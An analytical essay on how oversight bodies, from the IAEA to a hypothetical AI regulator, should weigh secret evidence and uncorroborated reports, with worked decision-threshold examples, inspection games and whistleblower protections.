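If secrecy makes findings harder to accept, a body needs to know what it gains from secrecy. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) examines this question at the IAEA. The dilemma is that a government that knows about a violation would gain from exposing it, but doing so may reveal how the government found out. In 1978, for example, the United States had clear signs that Pakistan was misleading it about a secret nuclear weapons programme, and kept them to itself.

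Removing the sensitive details before publication often removes what others need to check the claim, so a summary from a government with a stake in the matter looks like an unsupported assertion. Carnegie and Carson suggest that the government should instead give the details to an international body that can keep them secure, have its own experts test them and publish only its conclusion. About half of the international organisations in their data have some arrangement for receiving confidential information.

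To see whether this works, they collected records of intelligence disclosures to the IAEA and compared them with the full set of known nuclear proliferation cases. They found that after the agency strengthened its protection of such material, governments shared more intelligence and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities. The proposed explanation for the drop in facilities is that more sharing raises the chance of getting caught, which deters some governments and exposes others.

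The first result is easy to believe, but the second is less certain. The book version of the research describes its method as a before-and-after comparison, and much besides the IAEA's safes and computers changed in the early 1990s. The Cold War ended, and Iraq's programme shocked governments into action. Later, the Additional Protocol widened inspectors' access and commercial satellites improved. Any of these changes could have reduced the number of facilities. The number of *suspected* facilities would also fall if governments learned to hide them better.

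Secret disclosures are also difficult to count. The documents that Carnegie and Carson archived with their data come largely from American collections, including the CIA's public reading room, and from the IAEA. Disclosures by Russia, China or Israel are less likely to appear there. The IAEA also now acknowledges more openly that members give it information, so part of the apparent increase in sharing may only reflect this openness.

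Protection does not have to be perfect for governments to share information. One official told the political scientists Carnegie and Carson that members expected a few governments known for cyber espionage to get into some of the organisation's systems. Governments still shared information because the system kept it from everyone else. Carnegie and Carson also accept that confidential channels give well-informed governments quiet influence, since these governments choose what to send. Better protection therefore brings in more evidence but also strengthens the complaint that a few states direct the inquiry.

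### When publicity weakens a rule

Governments sometimes hide a violation even when they have no source to protect. Carnegie and Carson, in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018), argue that exposing a violator can damage the rule. Other states may learn that cheating is more common than they thought and expect less disgrace if they cheat too. A neighbour of the violator may also feel threatened and break the rule in self-defence.

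Their model has three states. State A may break the rule, an enforcer finds out if it does, and state B knows only what the enforcer reveals. If the enforcer can punish A severely enough to make it stop, it should publish what it found. If it cannot, publishing won't stop A and may lead B to break the rule too.

A simplified example shows where the balance lies. Let *s* be the chance that exposure makes A stop, and *r* the chance that B starts cheating if it learns of A's violation and A carries on. Silence leaves one violator. Exposure leaves, on average,

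*(1 − s) × (1 + r)*

If *r* is 50%, exposure reduces cheating only when *s* is above one third. Exposure leaves an average of 0.6 violators when *s* is 60% and 1.2 when *s* is 20%.

Carnegie and Carson report that, according to declassified documents, American leaders tended to conceal another country's nuclear programme when they thought that they could not reverse it and that others would respond in kind. But the argument that concealment preserves the rule gives an enforcer an excuse to protect its friends, and Carnegie and Carson warn that frequent concealment can destroy confidence in the whole system. The argument also leaves out the people whom a hidden danger might harm, such as those who live next to a country with a secret weapon.

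An oversight body can tell its members, or the people at risk, about a violation without making it public. When it does publish a violation, it should also publish the number of parties it checked and found compliant, so that readers do not conclude from one case that violations are common.

### Making secret evidence answerable

The simplest remedy is to tell the accused party what it allegedly did, where and when, but not who reported it or how they knew. The European Court of Human Rights required something similar in a 2009 case about terrorism suspects whom Britain had detained on secret evidence. It held that a detainee must receive enough detail to give his lawyers effective instructions. An allegation that he attended a particular camp in particular months would be enough, but a general claim that he is a danger to security would not. This remedy does not work when the details identify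 the source, as they do if only five people saw a failed test.

An independent reviewer with security clearance can examine evidence that the accused cannot see. British courts use special advocates, lawyers who see the secret evidence and argue against it on the accused person's behalf, but who generally may not discuss it with that person afterwards. The UN has had an ombudsperson since 2009 to review requests for removal from the Security Council's al-Qaeda sanctions list. Some governments show the ombudsperson confidential material. A recommendation to remove someone takes effect unless all 15 members of the sanctions committee reject it or one of them refers the case to the council.

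A reviewer's endorsement is useful only if the reviewer sometimes rejects cases. If a reviewer endorses 95% of sound cases and 90% of unsound ones, an endorsement has a likelihood ratio of about 1.06, so it is almost no evidence that a case is sound. If the reviewer endorses only 30% of unsound cases, the ratio is about 3.2. The body should therefore publish how many cases the reviewer has rejected, even if it cannot say which.

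Published standards of proof would have removed some of the confusion over what "very likely" meant in the Syria case and "overall, credible" in the Iran case. A body should say how sure it must be before it asks questions, inspects or condemns, preferably with a range of probabilities, and how sure it is in the case at hand. It should also say whether the finding would stand without the secret evidence, because this is the most reasonable question for the accused party to ask and answering it does not harm the supplier of the evidence.

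Recorded dissent would have helped most at Douma. The 2019 report could have included two pages setting out Henderson's calculation, why other engineers disagreed, and which tests might settle the matter. Critics would have quoted those pages, but they quoted the leaked version anyway, without the other engineers' reply. Governments might press staff from their own countries to dissent, so a dissent should be judged by its reasons and not by the number of people who sign it.

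Treating accusers equally means asking every supplier of evidence how it knows, what it stands to gain and what contrary evidence it has. The body can also record how often each supplier's reports prove correct. It cannot make a government report its allies, but it can invite other governments to contribute, as Russia did over Iraq, and use open sources to examine countries that nobody complains about.

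The last remedy is to separate fact-finding from voting on the consequences. At the IAEA and the OPCW, staff investigate and member states vote. This separation protects the finding only if the staff publish it before the bargaining starts.

### Companies as accused parties

An AI oversight body would face all these objections from companies as well as governments. Unlike governments, companies can usually take the body to court, and the court can order it to show its evidence. Before the European Commission fines the provider of an AI model, it must send the company its preliminary findings and hear the company's reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A case based on an intelligence summary that no judge may see would probably fail.

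| Remedy | If a company is accused | If a state is accused |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose the substance, protect the source | Suits most cases, but not a test that only a few employees saw | Depends on the supplying government's consent |
| Cleared independent reviewer | Suits well, since a court can supervise the reviewer | Difficult, because both sides must trust the same person |
| Published standard of proof | Suits well | Suits well |
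| Recorded dissent | Suits well once somebody has removed trade secrets | Useful, but governments may put pressure on their nationals |
| Equal treatment of accusers | Essential when competitors complain | Partial, since states will still protect their allies |
| Separate fact-finders from those who decide | Needs a deliberate division within a regulator | Already common, though the vote remains political |

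The reviewer is especially useful when the accused is a company, because companies have secrets of their own. In a trade dispute over shipbuilding, South Korea refused to hand over its shipyards' costs, saying that competitors would benefit. Carnegie and Carson note that the other side could not tell whether South Korea was protecting its firms or hiding a violation. A regulator has the same doubt when an AI company refuses to explain its training methods. A reviewer with no ties to competitors could examine the methods on the company's premises and report only whether they support its denial. The same reviewer could examine the secret evidence against the company, so each side would have to trust the reviewer with confidential information.

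The European Commission both investigates AI companies and decides on their fines, so it would have to create the last separation in the table for itself. It could ask members of the scientific panel who had no part in the original alert to assess the evidence, publish their assessment with any dissent, and leave the decision to other officials. The panel's rules do not provide for publishing a dissent alongside a finding, but nothing obvious prevents the Commission from doing so.

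Governments are the harder case because only a handful of them can collect useful intelligence about secret AI projects, and the two best placed, the United States and China, are each other's main rivals. If an American agency told an international body that a Chinese laboratory was hiding a dangerous model, China could raise all five objections, and its own intelligence services could make a matching charge the next day. The body could give both governments the same form and hold them to the same published standard, but it could appoint a reviewer whom both trusted with their secrets only if they had agreed on that person before either had an accusation to make.

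## When an uncorroborated report justifies action

An oversight body that can neither confirm nor dismiss a report still has to choose a response. Filing the report without acting on it can be the wrong choice if the danger is large. The body can compare its options by estimating the expected benefit of each.

### The action threshold

Let *p* be the probability that the report is true. Suppose that acting on a true report saves *B*, after subtracting the cost of the measure itself, and that acting on a false one costs *C*. The average gain from acting is

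*p × B − (1 − p) × C*

This is above zero when

*p > C / (B + C)*

The right-hand side is the action threshold. *B* and *C* must be in the same unit, such as dollars or lives. Each measure has its own threshold, as these invented figures show.

| Measure | Saved if the report is true (*B*) | Lost if it is false (*C*) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the company | 50 | 1 | 2% |
| Inspect | 300 | 10 | 3% |
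| Suspend the product | 1,000 | 100 | 9% |
| Name the company in public | 300 | 200 | 40% |

A governance body can justify suspension with little evidence because suspension would prevent so much harm if the report were true. It needs much stronger evidence for publication, which does less to stop the danger and may do lasting damage to the company's reputation.

A measure that passes its threshold is better than doing nothing, but another measure may be better still. In the first example, where the probability of a hidden model is 17%, the average gain is about 8 from asking and 87 from suspending. Suspending at once looks better only because this comparison leaves out the option of finding out more first.

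### Checking first

Suppose a test costs 5, catches 80% of real dangers and wrongly flags 5% of safe products. The regulator will suspend the product only if the test flags it. If the product has a 17% chance of being dangerous, testing first has an average gain of 127, compared with 87 for suspending at once, because it spares nearly all the innocent companies.

Doctors face the same choice when they decide whether to treat a patient, run a test or do neither. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should do neither below the lower threshold, test between the two, and treat without testing above the upper one. With the figures above, the regulator's thresholds are about 1% and 31%.

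A test is worth running only if some result would change the decision. If a regulator is 50% sure of a danger and the test would catch it only 20% of the time, a clean result still leaves the probability at 44%. The regulator would suspend the product whatever the result, so the test would just delay the suspension.

Delay also does harm, because a real danger continues during testing. Suppose the test takes a week, and waiting that long loses a fifth of the benefit of suspending. The regulator could prevent this loss by pausing sales for the week, and an innocent company would then lose 10 instead of 100. The best response then depends on the probability as follows.

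| Probability that the report is true | Best response |
|---|---|
| Below 1.6% | File the report |
| 1.6% to 4.5% | Test while the product stays on sale |
| 4.5% to 33% | Pause sales and test |
| Above 33% | Suspend without waiting for a test |

Above a third, even a clean test would leave too much risk to put the product back on sale. Below that, the pause is attractive because the regulator can reverse it. A shorter restriction also prevents less harm, so shortening one helps only when the regulator uses the time to learn something.

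A company that sells access to a model can cut off that access later, but it cannot undo publishing the model's files, because anyone may have kept a copy. A regulator that has doubts about a model should therefore act before the files are published, since it can expect to achieve very little afterwards.

Few bodies have enough staff to check everything. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (2026), a model of reporting in Britain's health service, assumes that investigating every report is not worthwhile because some are malicious. A body that cannot check every report should rank them by average gain per day of staff time. A 30-day test with an average gain of 60 yields 2 per day, while a half-day letter with an average gain of 8 yields 16 per day. The body should send the letters first, unless the danger in the larger case is growing quickly.

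### A released model and a biological weapon

The following three reports are invented, though some of their inputs come from published research. In the first, a researcher tells a regulator that a commercially available chatbot gives novices serious help with making a biological weapon, and attaches transcripts.

The regulator first defines "serious help", since almost any model can explain some biology. It takes the claim to mean that the chatbot would enable 10 more in every 100 science students to make a virus as complex as influenza. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that such a change, together with worrying results from a study of how attackers operate, might raise the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone terrorist from 0.1% to 0.6%. That equates to about 10,000 expected deaths or $120 billion in damage a year, or $10 billion a month.

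Evidence on how likely the claim is to be true is mixed. On a test of practical virology problems, human experts averaged 22% and recent models working alone scored 55% to 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. But *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial in which Active Site, a non-profit, had 153 novices try laboratory tasks involved in making a virus. After eight weeks, 5.2% of those with AI help had completed the three main tasks, against 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference that was not statistically significant. The models dated from mid-2025, so the result is weak reassurance about a model on sale in December 2026.

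The regulator sets a prior of 10%. It gives the transcripts a likelihood ratio of only 3, because an answer can look expert and still be wrong. One of the trial's authors told Hindustan Times that the models often gave plausible wrong answers, and a later analysis by SecureBio and RAND, listed by Homeland Security News Wire, also found frequent bad advice. The likelihood ratio of 3 raises the probability from 10% to 25%.

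Next the regulator has to estimate how much harm it could prevent. If would-be attackers can get the same help from another chatbot, withdrawing this one prevents little harm. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of whether the company's new model helped novices plan the reconstruction of a virus more than an existing model, Kimi K3, did. The trial involved no laboratory work, so it could not show whether the plans would succeed. Comparing each new model with the last one is also dangerous, because many small increases in risk can add up to a large one.

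Suppose other chatbots account for 90% of the risk, so that suspending this one would prevent $1 billion of expected damage a month. If the suspension costs users and the company $500 million a month, the threshold is 50%, and the regulator should not suspend the chatbot over a report that is 25% likely to be true. A filter that blocks dangerous biology questions might prevent $800 million of the damage and cost legitimate researchers $50 million. Its threshold is about 6%, so the regulator should ask for the filter immediately.

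The regulator also sends the transcripts to independent virologists, perhaps at the AI Biosecurity Lab that Britain set up in November 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, one of the lab's two purposes is to ensure that AI does not help anyone build a biological weapon. Suppose the virologists would confirm 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones. If they confirm this one, the probability that it is true rises to 60%. If they don't, the probability falls to 4%, and the regulator should lift the filter.

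Even at 60%, the filter is better than suspension because it prevents most of the same harm at a tenth of the cost. If the chatbot is unusually capable and accounts for half of the total risk instead of a tenth, suspension is better than the filter above 45%, so confirmation by the virologists would justify suspension. If the company has already published the model's files, neither measure does much, and the regulator should instead warn health agencies and the companies that make DNA to order.

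### A rival's hidden training run

In the second report, a government tells an international body that a rival is secretly training a model with 100,000 advanced chips, which violates an agreement to pause such work. It names a site but will not say how it knows.

The size of the alleged site affects how believable the claim is. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) find in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites can reliably spot data centres above about 10 megawatts if nobody is hiding them. Concealing a 130-megawatt site would be difficult but not impossible, as roughly a million AI chips worldwide may have no traceable owner.

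The body starts with a 5% probability that the charge is true. It thinks the accuser is three times as likely to make such a charge against a guilty rival as against an innocent one, which raises the probability to 14%. If the charge is true, strong countermeasures, such as cutting off chip sales and resuming training elsewhere, would save 1,000. If it is false, they would wreck the agreement, a loss of 300. The countermeasures are justified only if the probability is above 23%, so the body should not recommend them yet.

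An inspection is worthwhile, though. Suppose it costs 20, would find a project 60% of the time if one exists, and would wrongly appear to find one 2% of the time if none does. It would gain about 57 on average, while immediate countermeasures would lose 123. An apparent discovery would raise the probability that the project is real to 83%, and a clean inspection would lower it to 6%.

If the rival will not admit inspectors, it might provide readings from the site's electricity supply. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a detector that, in one tested setting, flagged 95% of training runs within three hours and all of them within six. But other kinds of computing can produce readings similar to those from training, and the readings do not cover projects in other buildings.

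The body also has to work out how long it can wait. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading AI power and a follower six months behind. At the start, a follower that secretly resumed work would need 12 months to catch up. After a year, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7, because both countries keep acquiring chips while the leader's models do not improve. These figures come from an illustrative scenario, but the time available would shrink in any pause during which computing power kept growing.

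Suppose negotiating an inspection takes four months and preparing countermeasures takes another three. A seven-month response is fast enough one year into the pause but too slow two years in. The body should therefore advise governments to start preparing while it negotiates. If this leaves only one month of preparation after the negotiations, governments can respond within five months, and they can abandon the preparations with little loss if the inspectors find nothing.

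Corroboration would affect the body's recommendation more than a change in the accuser's tone would. An independent report with a likelihood ratio of 5 would raise the probability to 44%. With these figures, countermeasures are better than waiting for an inspection when the probability is above about 39%, so the body would recommend them immediately.

### A failed safety test

The third report comes from an anonymous employee, who says that a model due for release in three weeks failed an important safety test. Failed tests are fairly common during development, so the regulator starts at a probability of 20%. Anyone can write an anonymous letter, so the regulator gives this one a likelihood ratio of 2, which raises the probability to 33%.

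The obvious step, asking the company about the test, could identify the employee because only five people saw it. Suppose a truthful answer would save 50 if the report is true, and asking would lose 1 if it is false. The regulator puts the expected harm to the employee from being identified at 30, so asking would save only 20 if the report is true. Requesting every safety result from the past three months would use 3 in staff time but reduce the expected harm to the employee to 3.

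The narrow question has a lower threshold than the broad request, 5% against 6%. But at 33%, the average gain is about 14 for the broad request and 6 for the narrow question. A regulator that chose a measure only because it had the lowest threshold would expose the employee needlessly.

It could also seek a two-week delay in the release. If the delay saves 200 when the report is true and loses 40 when it is false, the threshold is 17%, and the delay is justified. In the EU, the Commission might have to request a voluntary delay, because lawyers dispute whether the EU's rules cover a model that is still being tested.

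If the starting probability were 5% instead of 20%, the letter would raise it only to about 10%. The regulator should then request the results but not the delay. But if the company plans to publish the model's files, the release would be irreversible. The delay might save 2,000, and the probability needed to justify it would fall to 2%, so even 10% would be enough. If the company intends to keep the model for internal use, delaying the release achieves nothing, and the regulator needs to ask what the model is doing inside the company.

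### Checks that no report has caused

These calculations treat the reports as given. Once a body follows a known rule, companies, employees and rivals will adapt to it.

*Corruption, Intimidation and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2013) analyses how a company that can punish its employees might respond to a regulator's investigation policy. If the regulator investigates 80% of the companies that employees complain about and no others, any company under investigation knows that somebody has complained. A company can therefore warn the few people who know about its misconduct that they will all be punished if an investigator arrives. If the threat works, nobody complains, no investigator comes, and the company never has to carry it out. The regulator receives no complaints and may think the industry is honest.

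The regulator can weaken a company's threat to punish employees who complain by also investigating some companies without a complaint. Suppose a company believes there is a 10% chance that a particular employee has complained. If the regulator investigates only after complaints, an investigation raises that to 100%. If it investigates every complaint and also 20% of the companies nobody has complained about, an investigation raises it only to about 36%. The employee can then plausibly deny having complained, and a company that carried out its threat would often harm itself to punish someone who had kept quiet.

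Investigating fewer complaints has a similar effect. If the regulator investigates after 40% of complaints instead of 80%, the company's suspicion rises only to 18%. This is uncomfortable because the regulator would leave some credible complaints uninvestigated. Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest first finding a mix of complaint-driven and other investigations at which people are willing to complain, then increasing both kinds in the same proportion. That deters misconduct more strongly without making an investigation any more revealing.

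The number of complaints under a single policy is not a reliable measure of misconduct, since silence may reflect fear and complaints may be malicious. How that number changes when the policy changes is more informative. If the regulator doubles its rates of investigation both with and without a complaint, and the share of companies with a complaint falls from 30% to 10%, the theory implies that at least 20% were misbehaving under the old policy and at least 20% are honest under the new one.

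A British case is consistent with the theory. Until 2004, the panel that reviewed public companies' accounts investigated only after complaints. It then began to review a number of companies each year whether or not anyone had complained. Complaints rose from an average of 4 a year between 1999 and 2004 to 50 a year between 2005 and 2011. A company's own auditor is often best placed to spot bad accounts, and could now complain without an investigation revealing it as the source. But accounting standards across Europe were changing at the same time, and Chassang and Padró i Miquel call the case only a "suggestive anecdote".

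*Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (Richter and Kusner, 2026) proposes a way to protect whistleblowers when organisations such as AI laboratories are audited. It requires that adding or removing one report change the probability of any pattern of audits by no more than a chosen amount. If the limit is 10 percentage points, watching the audits can raise a company's chance of correctly guessing whether a particular report exists by at most 5 points.

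The simplest way to meet this limit is to audit the most-reported company some of the time and a random one otherwise. Richter and Kusner prove that this works badly. With 20 companies and a limit of 10 points, it picks the most-reported company at most 15% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. They do better by adding random noise to each company's running count of reports and auditing the company with the highest noisy total. This reliably picks the most-reported company if that company has many more reports than the others.

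Limiting how much one report can change the chance of an audit helps protect the employee who made it, but it hinders the body most when it has only a single uncorroborated report. If the limit is 10 percentage points, the body will usually not audit because of that report. Frequent random checks partly solve this problem, since the body may already have a visit planned that can cover the employee's concern. If the danger is grave and urgent, the body may have to accept a higher risk of exposing the employee, and it should discuss that risk with them first.

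### Inspectors and violators who anticipate each other

Random checks also deter misconduct that nobody reports. Game theorists study this in inspection games, where an inspector decides whether to check and another party decides whether to break the rules. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) begins with ticket inspectors in Munich. If a fare is €3 and the fine is €60, checking 5% of passengers makes fare dodging cost as much on average as buying a ticket. Avenhaus notes that real checks worked less well, partly because regular fare dodgers recognised the inspectors. An AI regulator that always tests models in the same week of the year would have a similar problem.

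In his arms-control version, a violator gains *d* if undetected and loses *b* if detected, so breaking the rules is not worthwhile when the chance of detection is above *d*/(*b* + *d*). For example, a company that would gain 10 by skipping a safety test and lose 90 if caught would be deterred by any chance of detection above 10%. Gan similarly finds that a 32% chance of timely detection is enough to deter a secret training run in his example. That level of detection would not ensure safety, however, because a country that tried anyway would still succeed 68% of the time.

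False alarms make deterrence harder. If every company obeys the rules, checks can produce only false alarms, so the inspector is tempted to stop checking. Companies notice and start to cheat. Avenhaus shows that the inspector can escape this cycle by announcing a rule for checks in advance and credibly sticking to it, even when recent checks have found nothing. A regulator should therefore fix a minimum number of random checks each year and protect their funding.

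Heavier fines are a poor substitute for inspections. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) describes the "paradox of penalties", in which a heavier penalty leads inspectors to check less often and leaves the rate of violations unchanged. In laboratory experiments, heavier penalties reduced inspections, but offenders also responded to them more than the theory predicts. Fines are therefore useful as long as the regulator does not cut inspections because of them.

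Severe punishment can also make accusations less informative. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) models an offender who might abuse several people, none of whom can prove it. If the punishment is heavy, the offender has a reason to abuse only one person, since several accusers are more convincing than one. A real victim then expects to be the only accuser and may stay silent. People base their reports more on what they expect others to do than on what happened, so the reports lose their value as evidence. One remedy in the model is a lighter punishment. An AI company could likewise confine a dangerous project to one small team, so a regulator that acts only after two complaints may never receive the second.

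### Rivals who lie

If competitors or hostile states learn that a regulator suspends products at 9%, they know roughly how convincing a false report has to be.

Suppose a company gains 10 when the regulator suspends a rival's product, and a company that files a false complaint has a 20% chance of being caught and losing 20. The expected penalty for lying is therefore 4. If the regulator suspends the product after half of false complaints, the expected gain from lying is 5, which exceeds the penalty. If the regulator asks questions and runs tests first, and suspends the product after only 5% of false complaints, the expected gain falls to 0.5. Checking first protects innocent companies from wrongful suspension and removes most of the incentive to accuse them falsely.

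False accusations also make honest ones weaker evidence, as do forgeries that are easy to make. The body should therefore use its own results to re-estimate the likelihood ratio for each kind of source every year. It should also withhold inspection findings from the accuser, since a state may make a false accusation to see inside a rival's laboratory.

### The probabilities are guesses

Critics of the rule can fairly say that nobody knows the numbers. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and specialists to predict the result of the Active Site trial. The median forecast was that 27% of novices with AI help would succeed, about five times the true figure, and the median virologist said 40%. In an earlier survey, experts had underestimated AI. Most thought it would not match a top team of virologists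 on the practical problems test until after 2030, but a model had done so by April 2025, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

An official who declines to suspend a product acts as if the probability that the report is true were below the threshold for suspension, even if they refuse to give a number. Officials who are unsure of the exact probability can use a range. If they think a report is between 5% and 30% likely to be true, the whole range is above the 2% threshold for asking a question, so they should ask it without arguing further about the exact figure.

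The objection is much stronger when the range includes values on both sides of the threshold, as this one does for a suspension, where the threshold is 9%. The formula cannot settle such a case, but it can show that a test would be valuable, and tests do reduce disagreement. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of the forecasts for a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 initially ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The range narrowed notably after the participants saw the trial's results and each other's forecasts. If no test is possible in time, someone has to make a judgment and sign it.

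### Enormous alleged harms

The formula also seems to give power to whoever makes the most alarming claim. If *C* is 100 and a letter alleges a harm of a billion, the threshold is one in ten million. No official can be that sure a letter is false, so the formula appears to require a suspension.

Part of the answer is that the body has to make its own estimate of *B*, which is what the measure would save. An author can write "a billion" as easily as "a thousand", so the larger figure is no evidence of a larger danger. Another letter could just as easily allege that suspending the model would cause a catastrophe, for example by depriving hospitals or network defenders of a tool they depend on. At a probability of one in ten million, officials cannot tell which letter is more likely to be right.

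This only partly removes the difficulty, because some technically serious arguments also combine a small probability with a vast harm. Setting a minimum probability of harm for each coercive measure would stop such arguments from overriding everything else. However, the body would then knowingly leave some products unrestricted despite a small chance of disaster. That is a real drawback, but the body could still ask questions and run tests at much lower probabilities, and might find enough evidence to meet the minimum.

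### What caution costs

A suspended model may have been helping doctors, vaccine researchers or people who defend computer networks. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. The word "could" matters because vaccine research and weapons research may begin with similar questions. Britain's new biosecurity lab aims to speed up medical research and prevent misuse, and a restriction that serves the second aim may harm the first.

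The formula can include these losses, which raise the threshold. In the example of a suspension that costs 100 and saves 1,000, suppose the true cost is 500 because the product is useful in medicine. The net saving falls from 1,000 to 600, and the threshold rises from 9% to 45%.

The objection is still useful as a warning about how officials will estimate the numbers. Journalists can name the victims when a regulator ignores a true report, but nobody knows who would have lived if the regulator had not delayed a medicine by suspending a model. Officials therefore have a personal reason to underestimate *C*. The body should have someone outside the case, preferably someone who knows how people use the product, estimate what those people would lose under a restriction.

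### What a company is owed

With a threshold of 9%, a regulator will suspend about ten innocent companies for each guilty one among cases just above the threshold. This may still be beneficial on average, but the innocent companies bear losses they don't deserve.

Governments sometimes restrict innocent people to protect others, as when they quarantine travellers who probably are not infected. A temporary restriction on an AI company can be defensible on similar grounds, provided that it is not a punishment. The company should hear the substance of the allegation and be able to answer it quickly and go to court. If the report proves false, the public should pay the company's direct costs, because the public received the protection. Compensation does not reduce the total loss, but it gives the regulator a reason to be careful.

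Two limits remain despite these replies. A body should not fine or publicly condemn anyone on an uncorroborated report, however large the alleged harm. Before imposing a restriction, it should also require a higher probability that the report is true than the calculation alone requires. If the estimates were accurate, a 20% minimum would mean that at most about four in five restricted companies were innocent. That is still a high proportion, so the restriction has to be short.

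### A procedure

The rules below combine the calculation with these limits. Their numbers are proposals, and a body should adjust them as it learns how accurate its estimates are.

| Step | Who decides | Minimum standard of proof | Deadline | Review and expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record the report and protect the source | Intake officer | None | 24 hours | A second officer looks again after six months |
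| Ask the accused party | Case officer | 2% | 3 days | The case officer closes the question if the answer settles it |
| Test or inspect | Head of testing | 5%, or random selection | Start within 10 days | A second analyst checks the result |
| Restrict temporarily | Three officials from outside the case | 20% | 48 hours | Ends after 14 days; renewal needs 50% and corroboration |
| State a finding or impose a fine | A separate panel | 75% and corroboration | 6 months | The accused can appeal to a court |

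Besides meeting the minimum, the officials must write down *p*, *B* and *C*, as ranges if necessary, and explain why a narrower measure would not be enough. Two analysts should estimate *p* separately before they talk to each other.

For the invented reports, the table permits the biology filter at 25% and the delayed release at 33%. At 14%, it permits an inspection of the alleged training site but no countermeasures. An international body usually cannot restrict anything itself, so when a state is accused, the body's fourth step would be a confidential recommendation to governments.

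Oversight bodies need to take particular care when receiving reports from employees of the accused company. The company may monitor its employees' computers, so encrypted email may not keep a report secret. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes that employees be able to visit a building that the oversight body has physically secured. It also suggests that the two sides agree in advance on what a whistleblower may disclose. Whistleblowers could describe the violation and give investigators leads, but could not hand over copies of models, data or code. An employee who stays within those limits gives the employer less reason to claim theft.

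The table needs one exception for emergencies. If waiting would make the harm irreversible, such as when a company is about to publish a model's files, the head of the body could impose a restriction below the 20% threshold. The restriction would last 72 hours, could not be renewed on the same evidence, and would require written reasons that a court could read. The average gain would still have to be positive on the body's own estimate of *B*.

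Expiry dates matter because officials rarely face criticism for leaving a restriction in place. The US government's order of June 2026 led Anthropic to switch off two models for 18 days. Under a 14-day limit, the government would have had to corroborate the report or let the order lapse four days earlier. The testers should therefore start work on the day the restriction begins.

The body should publish the rule, its minimum standards and the number of random checks, but keep secret which companies it will check and when. Each year it should also publish how often its estimates proved right. If it gave 40 reports about a 25% chance of being true and only two were, it has been far too credulous and should lower its likelihood ratios. It should also check a random sample of the reports it dismissed and include the results, because otherwise it won't know how many real dangers it missed.

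When a report proves false, the body should lift any restriction within a day and send a correction to everyone who received the allegation. If the allegation was public, the correction should be equally prominent. The body should pay the direct costs of the restriction and re-examine every open case that relies on the same source. The source should keep full protection after an honest mistake but lose it for knowingly lying, and a competitor that lied should also repay what the false alarm cost.
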